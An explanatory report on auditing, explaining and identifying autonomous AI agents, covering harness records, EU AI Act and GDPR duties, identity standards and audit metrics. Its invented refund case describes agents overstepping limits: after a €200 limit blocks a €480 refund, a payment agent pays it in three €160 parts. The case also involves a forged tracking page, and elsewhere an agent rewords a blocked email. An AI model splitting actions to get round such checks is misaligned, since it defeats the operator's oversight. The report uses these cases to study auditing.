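# Auditing and explaining autonomous AI agents, and verifying their identities and sources

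## What agents are, and what it means to audit, explain and identify them

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as produce text. Companies and individuals use agents to write software, search the web, update customer records, send email and make payments, often with little supervision. Auditing an agent means reconstructing what it did from trustworthy evidence and checking its actions against the rules that applied. Explaining its behaviour means finding out what caused it. Identifying an agent means establishing which agent acted, who runs it and on whose behalf it acted. The people who need this work include customers whose cases an agent handled, companies that run agents, regulators, and website operators who must decide whether to deal with an agent.

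Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) found no consensus on what counts as an agent when it wrote its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), so it described features that agents commonly share. They plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. The software developer Simon Willison favours a shorter definition that many engineers now share, in which an agent built on a large language model (LLM), a model that generates text, "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

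### The agent loop

The language model inside an agent takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a web page or pay anyone by itself. The harness, the program around the model, calls tools for it and usually records what happened. *SkVM* (2026), a paper on agents' skills, describes the harness as sitting between the model and the outside world, and every action passes through it.

At OpenAI, Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, set out the cycle for Codex, the company's coding agent:

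1. The harness assembles a prompt, which contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder.
3. If the model has requested a tool call, the harness carries it out and adds the request and its result to the prompt.
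4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call in it.

A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the instruction to the last action. The record is the account of the run that the harness writes. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single question to a model as the limiting case of a run, with one model call and no external action. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns its final message. That message may be just one line reporting that the job is finished, while the main product of the run is whatever the tool calls changed. Someone who read only the message would then learn very little about what the agent did.

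The prompt grows with every cycle, but a model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks at the end of each cycle whether the accumulated text has passed a threshold. When it has, a harness typically replaces the history with a shorter version, which is called compaction. In Codex, the shorter version includes an encrypted item that a reader cannot inspect. Liu (2026) counts opaque compaction among the risks to later audits in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University.

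Anyone reconstructing a run also has to account for memory and sub-agents. Memory is information that the harness stores and puts into later prompts, so a note from one run can affect another weeks later. Sub-agents are agents that another agent starts or calls. IMDA describes three common arrangements: agents that work in sequence, each taking the previous one's output; a supervising agent that calls specialists as if they were tools; and a "swarm" of agents that work at the same time and hand tasks to one another. Splitting up work lets a company give each agent its own tools and permissions. An agent that receives a task from another works from its own prompt, which may contain only part of what the first agent read.

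The harness also contains controls that limit which data and systems an agent can reach, screen its actions, or hold an action until a person approves it. IMDA's examples of actions that might need approval include deleting a database and making a payment above a set amount.

All of this affects behaviour as well as record-keeping. Liu cites a result in which an iterative loop raised the score of GPT-3.5, now an old model, on a programming test from 48.1% to 95.1%, higher than its successor GPT-4 scored without a loop. The model itself did not change, so testing a model alone provides rather little information about the agent a company builds from it. Liu concludes that evaluators should assess the model and harness together, which seems right for auditors too.

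### Why a run raises questions that a prediction does not

A model that scores loan applications makes one prediction from one input. To explain a score, an analyst can change only the applicant's income and see whether the score changes. Several standard explanation methods work roughly like this, by comparing inputs with outputs. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, argue that methods from this tradition fall short for agents, whose decisions build on one another and depend on a changing context. By the fifth action of a run, the prompt contains the results of the first four, and some of those actions may have altered the systems the agent reads from next, so the analyst no longer has a single input to vary.

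Longer runs are harder to get right, since small errors early in a run can grow. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, a run of *n* steps has no errors with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step run would be free of error only about 37% of the time. This calculation shows roughly why length matters, but it is not a forecast, because real steps are not independent and agents often repair their own mistakes.

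An investigator also can't rely on running the agent again to reproduce a disputed run. Liu cites τ-bench, a test in which agents deal with customers under a company's policies. In the results he reports, the best agents completed fewer than half the tasks, and in the retail part they succeeded in all eight attempts at a task less than 25% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a rerun still generates new text, in a world that has changed, and may take a different path from the original run.

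An auditor also needs to know the sequence of events that led to an agent's action. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions but omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email, that the agent tried again with different wording, and that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor with only the log cannot tell whether the agent did its job normally or worked around a rule. This problem hardly arises with a loan score, because there is no earlier attempt to leave out.

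### An invented case: the missing parcel

The following case is invented. An online shop uses a service agent to deal with complaints. The agent may refund up to €200 per order without a manager's approval. A customer reports that a parcel worth €480 is missing, and the run consists of eight actions:

1. The service agent reads the order.
2. It opens a tracking page that imitates the carrier's.
3. It tries to refund €480, and the refund limit blocks the attempt.
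4. It hands the job to a payment agent.
5. The payment agent pays a refund of €160.
6. The payment agent pays a second refund of €160.
7. The payment agent pays a third refund of €160.
8. The service agent emails the customer.

The shop here is both the operator, which is the organisation that runs the agents, and the principal, which is the person or organisation they act for. The operator and principal can be different, for instance when a person sends out a shopping agent that a software company runs.

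Anyone who looks into the case has five questions to answer:

- **What happened?** The customer has an email and three payments. The manager needs all eight actions, in order, including the one that failed.
- **Was it allowed?** The limit is €200 per order. Each payment was €160, and the three together came to €480.
- **Why was it done?** Something led from a blocked refund to three smaller ones, and from a tracking page to a decision to pay at all.
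- **Who is responsible?** Candidates include the shop, the suppliers of the model and the harness, whoever set the payment agent's permissions, and whoever put up the imitation page.
- **Was the information genuine?** The agent had a customer's report and a tracking page to go on, and the page did not come from the carrier.

Nian and colleagues centre an audit on the first, second and fourth of these. The other two need different methods, because even a complete and accurate list of an agent's actions may not show why the agent took them or whether it was relying on a forgery.

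### Accountability, auditing, explanation and related terms

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing, which writers on agents often use interchangeably. An agent system is accountable if an auditor can determine whether the agent complied with the rules and assign responsibility if it did not. It is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to judge. Auditing is the work of reconstructing and judging the agent's behaviour. Nian and colleagues set five conditions for a defensible audit, which concern actions, context, rules, responsibility and the integrity of the evidence. They argue that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. An auditable system is not necessarily accountable, though, since a company could keep excellent evidence that nobody ever examines.

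Monitoring means watching runs as they happen, so that a person or a program can step in. It may not leave useful evidence behind. Nian and colleagues give the example of a dashboard that stores prompts and tool names but omits approvals, which could be enough for the engineers on duty but not for an auditor.

An explanation is an account of why an agent acted as it did. It is faithful if it identifies what actually drove the behaviour, whether or not it sounds plausible. A model's own stated reasons are not always faithful. Many researchers use the related terms "interpretability" and "explainability" loosely. For Zhu and colleagues, interpretability generally refers to a person's ability to understand the cause of a decision, and explainability to the techniques that make a model's workings understandable.

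Transparency means being open about a system in general: that it is an agent, what it may do, what data it uses and who runs it. The shop could be transparent about its rule by publishing the €200 limit, yet still be unable to show what happened to a particular parcel.

Identifying an agent means saying which one it is, authenticating it means checking that claim, and authorising it means deciding what it may do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes a project that would apply all three to agents inside companies. The project would tie each action to the agent that took it, and link agents to specific users so that someone remains accountable. It would also track where an agent's prompts and data came from, since that affects whether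 the agent should be allowed to act.

### Hashes, keys, signatures, certificates and tokens

Much of the machinery for checking records and identities comes from ordinary computer security, and five terms cover most of it.

A hash function turns data of any length into a string of fixed length, called a hash. According to the *hash function* entry in NIST's security glossary, an approved function makes it infeasible to find an input that gives a hash specified in advance, or to find two different inputs that give the same hash. An auditor who has noted a file's hash can therefore detect later changes to the file. If someone changes €160 to €16, the file's hash will no longer match the one the auditor noted. However, the hash doesn't show who wrote the file or whether it was accurate to begin with.

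A digital signature helps establish who signed a piece of data. It relies on a pair of keys, which are long, mathematically related numbers. The owner uses a secret private key to compute the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a proper signature shows where the data came from and that nobody has altered it, and makes it hard for the signer to deny having signed. It does not hide the data, and a thief who copies the private key can produce signatures that pass the check.

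A public key is only a number, so the person checking it also needs to know whose it is. According to NIST's *certificate* entry, a trusted party called a certification authority signs a statement that ties the key to its owner. The statement may also specify how the owner can use the key and for how long. A genuine certificate is evidence of the owner's name, but the owner can still be dishonest.

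An access token is a string that a program presents to a service in place of a password, and it represents permission for a specific scope and duration of access. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the web standard for such tokens, gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. If she gave the printing service her password, it could reach everything in her account, and she could cut it off only by changing the password. Instead, she logs in with a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service a token for the photos. A draft successor, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* by Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), keeps the same purpose. Agents already use these tokens. Booth and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools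 and data, uses OAuth as its main way of authorising access.

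## Finding out what law and official guidance require

An auditor judges a run against the operator's own rules, such as the shop's €200 limit, and against the law. Few laws name agents, so much of the work is finding out which general rules cover a given agent, who must comply and from what date. The European Union has detailed rules, some of which already apply. The main official documents on agents from the United States and Singapore are voluntary, but they deal with identity and delegation more directly than the EU rules do.

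### Which EU duties apply, and when

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has no separate category for agents. The European Commission states on its help desk page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are sufficient to cover them. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary at this stage".

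The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both. (The Act also has the word "operator", but gives it a wider meaning that takes in providers and deployers alike.)

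Most of the duties on logging and oversight apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they serve a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education, credit assessment or law enforcement. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that is covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were late. The postponement covers Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 and 26. Articles 50 and 86 kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 under Article 113.

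| Provision | Who must comply | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Art. 12 | Provider of a high-risk system | Build in automatic logging | Dec 2027 or Aug 2028 |
| AI Act, Art. 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Give deployers the information they need to use the system properly | Dec 2027 or Aug 2028 |
| AI Act, Art. 14 | Provider of a high-risk system | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Dec 2027 or Aug 2028 |
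| AI Act, Art. 19 | Provider of a high-risk system | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Dec 2027 or Aug 2028 |
| AI Act, Art. 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Assign human oversight, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Dec 2027 or Aug 2028 |
| AI Act, Art. 50(1) | Provider of a system that interacts with people | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI | Aug 2026 |
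| AI Act, Art. 86 | Deployer of most Annex III systems | Explain certain decisions on request | Aug 2026 |
| GDPR, Arts. 15(1)(h) and 22 | Organisation that controls the personal data | Limit and explain fully automated decisions with serious effects | May 2018 |

Article 86's early start date probably has little effect for now. The right to an explanation covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the provision that classifies those systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A court could disagree, but someone who demanded an explanation under Article 86 today would have a weak case.

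Under the transitional rule in the Omnibus, a high-risk agent already in service when the duties begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although agents intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Companies often change their agents by moving to a newer model or adding a tool, and they will have to judge whether each change is significant enough to bring the agent under the rules.

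### Logs and oversight for high-risk agents

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, follow how the system performs after its release and monitor its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that search for a face in a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

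No such list exists for an agent that screens job applicants. Article 12 does not mention prompts, tool calls, blocked attempts or approvals, so the provider has to work out which events the agent must log to serve the article's purposes. The Omnibus provides for Commission guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which could settle some of these choices.

Articles 13 and 14 affect what an investigator can do with the logs. Under Article 13, the provider's instructions must cover the system's capabilities and limits and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret its logs. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. With an agent, it matters a lot when they can intervene. A recruiter can ignore a bad score, but a manager who sees a payment only after it has left the account can no longer override it.

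Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. It must also tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. The deployer must keep logs for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

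The provider and the deployer each have to keep logs only when those logs are under their control. The deployer, the supplier of the harness and the model company may each hold part of the record of one run, and neither retention duty requires anyone to combine the parts. Article 25 helps somewhat by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. Breaches of that duty are punishable by fines.

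They also gave the AI Office, a part of the Commission, powers to investigate the systems it supervises directly, including those whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. AI Office staff can inspect premises, copy records and question employees. They can also order a company to explain its system and retain data, and can appoint outside auditors. A company that refuses to submit to an investigation risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. These powers apply whether or not a system is high-risk. However, an order to retain data cannot recover events that a harness never recorded.

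### Telling people that they are dealing with an agent

Article 50(1) requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this to agents that make bookings, manage correspondence, negotiate contracts or buy things. In the Commission's view, such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting.

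The second half of the Commission's reading goes further than the wording of Article 50(1), which mentions only that the person is interacting with an AI system. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider whose agent concealed its principal would be taking a legal risk, but a court might not accept the Commission's reading.

Providers often cannot predict who an agent will interact with, so the Commission wants them to build in disclosure wherever the agent is reasonably likely to deal with a person. It also wants agents to identify themselves to the people instructing them at key steps such as authorisation and reporting, including when an agent relies on output from other AI systems.

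A label at the top of an email would be acceptable disclosure, but a notice buried in the terms and conditions would not be enough by itself, and neither would a vague reference to an "assistant". The Commission also suggests using verifiable credentials where feasible, and mentions the EU's digital identity wallets as a possible place to store evidence of an agent's identity and authority.

The duty in Article 50(1) does not cover calls between machines whose output is not meant to reach a person. If an agent queries another company's system and no human is involved, the article gives that company no right to know what is calling or on whose behalf.

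### Explaining automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any agent that handles personal data, whether or not the AI Act classes it as high-risk. Its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A controller may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

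Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22, on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

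The case also dealt with trade secrets. A company that considers the disputed information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

For agents, the important words are "actually applied", because a model's stated reasons would probably not meet this standard unless they were faithful. The Court's suggestion to explain how different data would have changed the result is also hard to follow for an agent, since rerunning it on the same data may change the result too.

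Article 86 of the AI Act will fill part of the gap that the GDPR leaves. It will cover decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk AI system's output, even if a person makes the final choice. The affected person will be able to ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right will apply only where other EU law does not already provide it.

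It is unsettled how detailed that explanation must be. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. On that view, a deployer would have to say more than that it had used an AI system and considered the customer's history. Someone contesting a rejected application would need to know which information had counted against them, which could include a document an agent found partway through its run. Article 86 does not say whether "main elements" includes this level of detail.

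### Official guidance outside the EU

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) surveyed the rules of five jurisdictions in April and found that the United States had no federal law on AI identity. The most relevant official document is the NIST concept paper by Booth and colleagues, published on 5 February 2026 and open for comment until 2 April. Its areas of work are identification, authorisation, delegation, logging and data tracking, but it imposes no duties.

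Booth and colleagues devote much of the paper to questions, such as how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, and how a company could give it only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. They also ask how to make logs of agents' actions and intent tamper-proof, and how to trace those actions back to a human authorisation. The project would leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later because companies have more control over their own, but the outside agents are the ones a website operator most needs to identify.

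NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract for a conference session on 10 November. Galluzzo, who co-wrote the concept paper, said the feedback had shaped a planned project to demonstrate the identification, authentication and authorisation of agents. The concept paper promised an eventual practice guide with worked examples, but it does not contain the instructions a company might need now. Otsuka and colleagues consider its direction sound but say it lacks guidance on implementation.

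A second American effort, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, began in February 2026 at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research into agent security and identity. It does not create legal duties either.

Singapore's IMDA framework, published in January 2026, is also voluntary but closer to a set of instructions. It recommends that organisations assess and limit an agent's risks before deployment, keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls and give users the information they need to act responsibly. The shop's refund limit fits this approach.

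The Australian government goes further on records for its own agencies. *Statement 4* of its technical standard for AI requires them to "provide end-to-end auditability" and suggests logging who modified a system, under what authority and for what reason. Those suggestions concern changes to the system, but the same details would be useful for each action an agent takes.

### The refund agent under these rules

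The shop's agent is almost certainly not high-risk, because handling complaints about missing parcels is not an Annex III purpose. The AI Act's duties on logging, oversight and explanation would therefore not apply to it even after December 2027. That would change if the shop also used the agent to decide which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. A shop whose case is less clear could consult the Commission's guidelines on classification, which were in draft when the law firm Paul, Weiss described them in *Next stop on the digital omnibus*.

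Article 50(1) applies. The email to the customer should make clear that an AI agent sent it and, if the European Commission's reading is right, that the agent acted for the shop. If the shop built the agent itself, it is the provider and must ensure this. If it bought a finished product and uses it unmodified, the duty falls on the supplier. The Commission also says that in complaints handling, a single notice may not be enough and reminders are likely to be necessary.

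The GDPR's rules on automated decisions are harder to apply. This customer received the full €480 and has little to contest. If the agent had refused the refund with no person involved, she could argue that the refusal had a legal or similarly significant effect on her, since it denied her money she was owed. The shop might reply that €480 is too small a sum to have such an effect. But the regulation sets no threshold in euros, and the credit check in the Austrian case prevented a contract worth only €10 a month.

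In any case, she can ask the shop for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, which would include parts of the record of the run. So although the AI Act doesn't require the shop to keep a log of this agent, the shop would struggle to answer her or defend a refusal without one.

None of these rules prohibits three payments of €160. The payments are questionable because of the shop's own limit, and whether the payment agent broke that limit depends on what authority the service agent passed on. The handover was a call between machines, so Article 50(1) did not require any disclosure. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its delegated authority, and they found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. Ordinary contract and consumer law still protects the customer, but it is much less help to a manager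 trying to find out where the mistake was made.

Most of these duties don't cover the imitation tracking page either. Even the deployer of a high-risk agent only has to ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. The shop did not control that page, which the agent opened on its own during the run.

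## Deciding what the record of a run must contain

Even for high-risk agents, the AI Act leaves the provider to choose which events to log. Nian and colleagues choose them by starting from the verdict an auditor has to reach and working back to the evidence it requires.

### The five parts of a verdict

They write the verdict as *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*). Each part depends on a different condition:

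- *s* is the action under audit, such as one of the payments. It requires action recoverability, meaning that an auditor can reconstruct the action from the record.
- *c* is the context of the action, including earlier attempts and approvals. It requires lifecycle coverage, meaning that the record covers every phase of the run.
- *ν* is the finding that the action complied with a stated rule or violated it. It requires policy checkability, meaning that the record contains enough to decide.
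- *r* is the component, or chain of components, responsible for the action. It requires responsibility attribution, meaning that an auditor can trace the action back to the principal.
- *σ* is the protection on the evidence. It requires evidence integrity, meaning that nobody can alter the record without detection.

Each condition except integrity has two metrics for the record's content. Suppose, for example, that the shop's record has three gaps. It omits the blocked attempt to refund €480, and its entries for the three payments do not include an order number or show which agent requested the payments.

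The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Relevant actions include tool calls, database queries, approvals and handovers. The shop's record contains seven of the eight, so its coverage is 87.5%. Record fidelity is the average share of necessary fields recorded for the actions that appear. If an auditor needs the time, recipient, amount and order number of each payment, each of the three payments scores 75% because the record has only three of those four fields. The other four entries are complete, so the average is 89%. A log that listed only the names of the tools would have full coverage but very low fidelity.

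Both scores look respectable, but the missing action is probably the most important one in the run. An auditor needs it to see that the agents paid out in three parts the same sum that the refund limit had just blocked. Otherwise the payments look legitimate, since the customer could have lost three items worth €160 each.

Lifecycle phase coverage is the share of the run's phases that an auditor can identify from the record. Gap burden is the amount of activity in the missing phases, measured in steps or time. Suppose the shop divides the run into enquiry, blocked refund, handover, payment and notification. Its record covers every phase except the blocked refund, so phase coverage is 80% and gap burden is one step. Nian and colleagues use both metrics because a record with 90% phase coverage could lack a single step or a thousand. The scores also depend on how the shop defines the phases.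 If it counted the blocked refund as part of the enquiry, phase coverage would rise to 100% without any change to the record.

Nobody can calculate coverage from the record alone, because a phase that the harness failed to record looks the same as one that never happened. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might help, but they treat the problem as open. The shop could stage a test run whose actions it knows beforehand. It could also compare the record with a ledger, a second account of the run written by a system outside the harness, such as the payment company's.

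### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Policy checkability concerns rules that a machine can test, which Nian and colleagues call structural policies. One of their examples is a rule that an agent must get the user's approval before using a certain tool. Checking a record against such a rule gives one of three results: comply, violate or undecidable.

Their main formal result concerns the third outcome. Let *F* be the set of fields that a rule requires, and let *S* be the steps that could provide evidence about the rule, including any approvals. If some field in *F* is missing from the record of every step in *S*, the rule is undecidable. This follows because a rule is decidable only if the fields recovered from the steps in *S* together include everything in *F*, and a field missing from every step is also missing from the combined set.

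To check the shop's limit of €200 per order, an auditor needs the amounts, the order numbers and the approvals. Without order numbers, the auditor cannot tell whether the three payments of €160 belong to three orders, which would all comply, or to a single order, which would break the limit. Further analysis of the record would not help, because the entries would be identical in both cases.

With the order number, the auditor can add up the payments. They total €480 on one order with no approval, which violates the rule. (This assumes that the harness records approvals whenever managers give them. Otherwise the absence of an approval would prove nothing.)

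The same gap affects every rule that applies per order, such as a ban on refunding an order twice. Logging more events does not help if the new entries also lack the order number. The structural policy decidability rate is the share of an operator's rules for which an auditor can tell from the record whether the rule was followed. If two of the shop's four rules applied per order, its rate would be 50%.

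The other metric for this condition, audit detection latency, is the time between a violation and when the record makes it detectable. The second payment broke the limit because it brought the total to €320. If payment entries reached the record only overnight, the third payment would have left the account before the violation could be detected.

Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result", and it does not guarantee that a rule is decidable whenever its fields are present. If only one of the three payments carried the order number, the record would contain that field, but the auditor still could not add up the payments. The auditor does not always need a rule's usual fields either, since a single refund of €300 would break the limit whichever order it belonged to. A rule that is undecidable from the harness's record may also be decidable from the shop's payment system.

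Still, no later analysis can restore a field that left no trace, so the operator has to choose which fields to record before the run. The result suggests doing this by writing down the rules, listing the fields each rule needs, and checking that the harness records them.

### Tracing an action back to the principal

Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the record gives the whole chain, from the component that acted back to the principal. For each payment, the chain runs from the payment agent through the service agent to the shop. The payment entries do not name the service agent, so their recorded chains stop at the payment agent. The blocked attempt is not in the record, so it has no chain. That leaves four complete chains out of eight, or 50%. Attribution chain depth is the average number of components recovered per action. It is about 1.4 here and would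 be about 2.4 in a full record.

The record needs the wording of the handover and the permissions that came with it, as well as the names of the two agents, because even a complete chain does not show who was at fault. The service agent may have asked for a €480 refund and left the method to the payment agent, or it may have asked for three payments of €160. It also may not have passed on the €200 limit.

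Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if its metrics for coverage, fidelity, phases, gaps, decidability, attribution and integrity all meet thresholds set by the operator. They don't explain how to choose the thresholds, and they have not yet audited a single deployed system on all five conditions. A record that omits the blocked refund would still meet an 85% threshold for action coverage. The metric gives reading an order the same weight as refusing a payment, so an operator would do better to require the record to include every payment, refusal and approval, whatever the overall coverage.

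### A minimum list of fields

For most agents, these conditions lead to roughly the following list:

- the time of each event and its place in the sequence
- the versions of the agent and the model, either of which may change before anyone investigates
- the instructions in force, including limits such as the €200 rule and any stored memory that the harness put into the prompt
- the arguments and result of each tool call, which for a payment include the amount, recipient and order number
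- the sources the agent read, with a copy of their content, because an imitation tracking page may be gone the next day
- approvals, with the person who gave each one and exactly what they approved
- retries and refusals, with the rule that blocked the action
- delegation, with the wording of the task and the permissions passed on

### Draft formats and their standing

An operator looking for a ready-made format will find drafts. Individuals submitted two of them to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Such drafts expire after six months unless someone updates or replaces them, and the IETF considers it inappropriate to cite them except as work in progress.

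The more detailed of the two is in *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), whose current version dates from 19 August and expires in February 2027. The IETF's page for the first version listed no stream, the route by which a draft can become a published document. Each entry must include the time, the agent's identity and version, and the type of action and its outcome. The permitted outcomes include "denied", and an optional field gives the reasons for a refusal. A harness must record a denial before the action would have run, because an entry written afterwards does not prove that any check took place. For high-risk systems, an entry must precede every payment.

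However, Sharif's draft stores only a hash of each tool call's arguments. An auditor who already has the original arguments can confirm that they match, but cannot read an amount or an order number from the hash. The tool-call entries alone would therefore not be enough to check whether the agent kept to the refund limit. The operator has to keep the original data in a separate system and link it to each entry. The draft's account of the law also needs checking, because it still gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's logging duties, although the Omnibus had postponed them the month before.

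*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes an overall design and gives example records with placeholder field names. The draft was due to expire on 19 November 2026. It proposes separate records for conversations with users, actions, delegation and changes in permissions. An auditor could read the permission records in sequence and work out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment. The user, the agent and each outside service produce their own records, which share an identifier. The payment company would therefore record the request it received, whatever the agent reported.

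The third format, in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, comes from an open-source project whose tools many companies already use to monitor software. The format defines standard names for the data that programs emit about each operation. It makes the arguments and results of tool calls optional and omits instructions, inputs and outputs by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add the agent's name and version and an identifier for the data source. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists no attributes for approvals, refusals or delegation chains. The project still marks these conventions as in development. They moved to their own repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the repository had no official release by 21 August.

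| What to record | Sharif | Kuehlewind and Birkholz | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Required | In the examples | Yes |
| Agent and model version | Agent required, model optional | Agent's identifier only, in the examples | Both, where available |
| Instructions in force | Hash of the configuration | In conversation records | Optional |
| Tool arguments and results | Hashes only | Operation and target, in the examples | Optional |
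| Sources read | Hash of the tool's response | Hash of the tool's output | Identifier of the data source |
| Approvals | Optional | Yes | No |
| Refusals | Yes | By people; unclear for blocked tool calls | Only as a general error |
| Delegation | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the three would show by default that the payments broke the refund limit. An operator that already uses OpenTelemetry could come close to the minimum list by switching on the optional fields and adding its own for approvals, refusals and delegation, but it could not yet claim to follow an established standard.

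### Privacy, storage and retention

Recording does not slow an agent down much. Aegis is a program that checks each tool call before it runs and records the call and the decision. Nian and colleagues, whose group includes the program's developers, report that in tests it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

Storage can be a bigger problem, because the harness sends the model a longer prompt in every cycle. If each cycle adds one unit of text, a record that saves every prompt in full contains *n*(*n* + 1)/2 units after *n* cycles. After 100 cycles that is 5,050 units, about 50 times the amount of new text. A harness can avoid this by saving only what each cycle adds, but it must also save the shortened history after every compaction, because the model works from that version afterwards.

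Privacy is the most difficult problem with keeping detailed records. A record detailed enough for an audit may contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, but data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but do not work out a solution.

For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference to it in the main record, so that different people can access each. The shop could keep amounts, order numbers, approvals and refusals readable in the main record, since its rules depend on them, and put prompts, emails and copies of web pages in a restricted store. Engineers could then find most faults without reading customers' messages, and an auditor could get access to both. The main record would still contain personal data, because an order number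 can be linked to a customer.

Hashing may not hide a short or predictable entry, because someone who knows roughly what it contained can hash likely values until one matches. The identifiers that link records can also reveal information about users. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that services sharing an identifier can connect a user's activities, and they suggest using a different identifier for each service where possible.

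Sharif recommends keeping records for 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others. The separate stores for the main record and message content need compatible retention periods. If the shop kept the main record for six months but deleted message content after 30 days, and a customer complained in the third month, the shop would still have the list of actions but not the tracking page.

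When a person has the right to have their data erased, Sharif's draft replaces the entry with a "tombstone" that keeps its identifier, time and place in the sequence but destroys its content. An auditor can still see that an action of a certain type took place. But if the tombstone replaces the record of one of the three payments, the auditor can no longer add up the refunds. Before erasing an entry, an operator therefore has to check whether an open dispute or a legal duty requires keeping the data.

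### Rules that a machine cannot check

Nian and colleagues argue that all five conditions are necessary, because each can fail while the others hold. They also argue that candidates for a sixth either fall under the existing five or, like privacy, limit how an operator may collect evidence. They do not formally prove that the list is complete, and they accept that new kinds of agent might require further conditions.

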